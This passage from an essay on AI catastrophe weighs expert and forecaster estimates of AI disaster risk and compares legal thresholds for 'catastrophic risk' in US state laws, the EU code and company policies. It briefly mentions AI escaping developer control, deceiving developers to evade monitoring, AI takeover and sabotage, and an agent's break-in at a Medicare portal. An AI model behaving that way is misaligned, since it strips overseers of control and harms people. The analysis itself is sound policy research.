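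The biggest weakness of the argument is practical, as MacAskill acknowledges. The figure of 36 compares solving two problems completely, and nobody knows how to make a future perfect. If a million dollars could remove 50 times as large a share of the risk of catastrophe as of the shortfall in flourishing, it would do more good spent on survival. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that anyone can predict the effects of work on flourishing at all. For example, a treaty on space resources signed now might block a much better one written later with the help of superintelligence.

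MacAskill says the argument doesn't work for people who think catastrophe is very likely. One of them, commenting on the launch post, considers any estimate of AI disaster below 10% indefensible. But the risk has to be much higher than 10% for catastrophe to be the larger problem. If F is 10%, surviving futures would on average be a tenth as good as the best. The shortfall in flourishing is then nine times as large a problem as catastrophe when the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the two are equal when it is 90%. The estimate of F matters just as much. If F is 50%, the two problems are already equal at a 50% chance of catastrophe.

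## What do expert estimates and legal thresholds say about the size of the harm?

The likelihood of catastrophe partly determines whether money does more good by preventing it or by improving the futures in which people survive. Researchers have asked hundreds of specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate that likelihood. Lawmakers and AI companies have decided how much harm counts as catastrophic, and their thresholds range from about 50 injured people to the end of humanity.

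### A scale that tops out at a million deaths

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The list of 24 risks ran from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

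| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
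| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Worldwide collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in |

An event could reach the top level in any one area. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would qualify on financial cost alone. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the researchers raised the top threshold after a trial run showed that some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year.

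The experts considered one scenario in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table below gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks.

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
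| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

If nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic measures, five still do, and none falls below 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because catastrophic outcomes in different categories are probably correlated. If they were independent, 18 risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

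The study also gives each risk an average severity from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both score 3.49, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to end in catastrophe. Averaging treats each step on the scale as equal, so a risk that is certain to kill a few dozen people scores 3, the same as a risk that is equally likely to do nothing or to kill a million.

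The same problem is larger at the top level. A disaster that killed 2 million people would get a 5, as would human extinction or a permanent world dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A scale like this can rank risks by how likely they are to exceed a high threshold, but it can't show how far they might exceed it.

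### Fifty deaths, or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them in May and June about two sizes of disaster.

The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if it happens at all, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031.

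Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, which is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, in which experts gave a single category of risk a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. Measured in deaths, catastrophic harm in that study means a million, 20,000 times the institute's threshold. The Delphi estimate may be higher partly because its scale also covers damage to democracy, privacy and rights. The mix of respondents probably raised it too. Only 20% of the 826 experts whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly completed the survey, other respondents volunteered, and all of them rated their own specialities. People who study a danger tend to be worried about it. The Delphi percentages are therefore better evidence about which risks these experts fear most than about the chance of a million deaths.

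In the institute's larger disaster scenario, more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For this scenario, the experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance that AI causes such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
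|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. They disagreed over whether a disaster would get that large, because some expected smaller ones to frighten governments into acting first.

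Together, the two questions show roughly how quickly the experts think probability falls as the death toll rises. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, 16 million times as many as 50. The probability by 2050 falls only from 62% to 5% with rapid progress, or to 1% with slow progress. On average, it halves each time the number of deaths grows about 100-fold in the rapid case, or 16-fold in the slow one. This tail is far fatter than the ones that worried economists in the climate change debate. A 62% chance of 50 deaths comes to 31 expected deaths, while a 5% chance of 800 million comes to 40 million.

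This comparison is crude, because the smaller event could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, and the 62% estimate isn't conditional on either speed of progress. But if it is roughly right, nearly all of the expected harm comes from the largest disasters, and no survey question distinguished among those.

### Older estimates of the risk this century

In 2020, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years as 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He offered these figures as his own rough judgement, and they predate nearly everything people now know about large language models. Each estimate is a single probability that covers extinction, permanent collapse and lock-in together.

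Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent several months trying to persuade one another. They finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. The AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance.

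The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. They gave AI a 0.38% chance of ending humanity by 2100 and nuclear war a 0.074% chance. Specialists in each field gave higher estimates, 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war.

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity gives a rough estimate of severity. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figures imply about an 18% chance that it would go on to kill everyone, compared with about 2% for nuclear war. The specialists' figures imply 25% and 7%. These are ratios of medians, so they need not match what any one forecaster believed. The two groups disagreed by a factor of eight about how likely AI was to cause extinction, but both groups' figures imply that a disaster of this size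 would be more likely to end in extinction if it were caused by AI than by nuclear war.

### Which group was right?

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and none of those 38 concern existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* reports that the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did no better than a forecast of no change, but the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

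The superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected far more progress than has occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply too cautious about technology in general.

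The experts' accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show that they were also right about extinction. The institute found practically no correlation between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of any long-term risk. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that capable AI is manageable.

The 2026 survey gives some idea of how much a mistake about the speed of AI progress should matter. Suppose a forecaster raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, with slow progress as the only alternative. On the median expert's figures, the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is nearly double, but disagreements about AI risk are much larger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants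 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

### What the questions leave out

In that project's question, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. An AI that took permanent control, ran an enormous economy and kept 2 million people in comfort would not count. Many people who worry about AI expect a takeover to look more like this than like a ruined economy, so their answers to such a question understate what they fear.

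Surveys of AI researchers mostly use looser wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The two medians can't reflect a consistent set of beliefs, since an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause.

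The general public's answers depend even more on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked for very small probabilities, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

Better wording would make these probabilities more reliable, but readers would still learn little from them about how severe the harm would be. Someone who answers "5%" to a question about extinction or a similar outcome has not said whether people would die or lose control, whether the AI would go on to occupy other star systems, or whether the future that followed would contain anything worth having.

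After each question about extinction, researchers could ask experts what share of the future's value would be lost, or how likely survivors would be to regain control within a century. The answers would be guesses, as the probability estimates already are, but they would at least show whether people who agree about the chance of a disaster also agree about its size.

### Catastrophe as a legal term

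Lawmakers have needed much more concrete definitions. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful "frontier" models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

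- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and dangers from information that people could easily find elsewhere. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the threshold as more than 50 deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an incident could meet the threshold without killing anyone.

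The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that an Illinois law with a virtually identical definition takes effect the same day.

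Earlier versions of both bills set a higher death threshold but the same dollar threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's first threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion, and a California State Assembly analysis gives the same figures for an earlier draft of SB 53. Those figures equate each death with $10 million, the usual American value of a life. Lowering the threshold to 50 deaths raised the amount per death to $20 million.

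The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by a model's reach and by whether harm to health, safety, rights or society can spread at scale, not by a number of deaths. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, must look for such risks and reduce them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that these risks range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, which the American definitions leave out. The code also sets deadlines for reporting particular harms, which BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A single death must be reported within ten days.

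AI companies usually mean something much larger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote says this is the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and that Anthropic deals with California's definition in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, the policy is concerned with events at least as bad as Covid-19, which killed at least 7 million people, 140,000 times California's threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 fell in between, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

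Most of these definitions pair a number of people with a sum of money, and the amount per person varies considerably from one definition to another.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
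| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues, top level | Over 1 million dead | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |

These figures determine which disasters count as catastrophic, though nobody meant them as prices for a life. A cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed 40 people would be catastrophic under California's law. It would fall below both of the Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds, and on deaths and money alone it would not reach the top of the Delphi scale. Comparing "catastrophic risks" across these sources therefore requires checking the death and dollar thresholds in each.

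### Why a low threshold suits a court

A regulator can count 51 injured people and add up repair bills. A threshold that only a global disaster could meet would be useless for enforcement, because courts might not survive to apply it and it might take centuries to establish whether a loss of control was permanent. A low threshold also covers larger harms, since a company that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will probably find many of the ways it could kill 50 million.

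The threshold for reporting is lower still. In California, a developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if, outside a test, a model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York allows 72 hours. Requiring reports of deception is sensible because it may be a better warning of a large disaster than a small accident would be. But an incident like the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal in June would probably not have to be reported under either law, because, according to the public account, nobody was hurt, the damage was small, and the agent didn't deceive OpenAI.

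The threshold can't distinguish between disasters of very different sizes. A single airliner crash could meet it, and human extinction would exceed it about 160 million times over, not counting people who might have lived later. Both count as catastrophic risks. A developer that cuts the chance of such a crash from 2% to 1% has nearly halved its catastrophic risk by this measure, even if the chance of extinction has risen from zero to 0.1%.

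The American definitions don't cover gradual disempowerment, since it need not involve a single incident or any injury. They also exclude most of what the Delphi experts meant by concentration of power, which those experts ranked among the five most severe risks.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to measuring what matters for the long run. One of its thresholds covers AI systems whose sabotage could make a later worldwide disaster "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. The threshold depends on whether people could undo the damage, and it applies before anyone has died. It is also much harder to enforce, because a company and a regulator could disagree indefinitely about whether the odds had risen.

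California's law allows but does not require large developers to set "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could assess a risk to 50 people separately from a risk to everyone. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.
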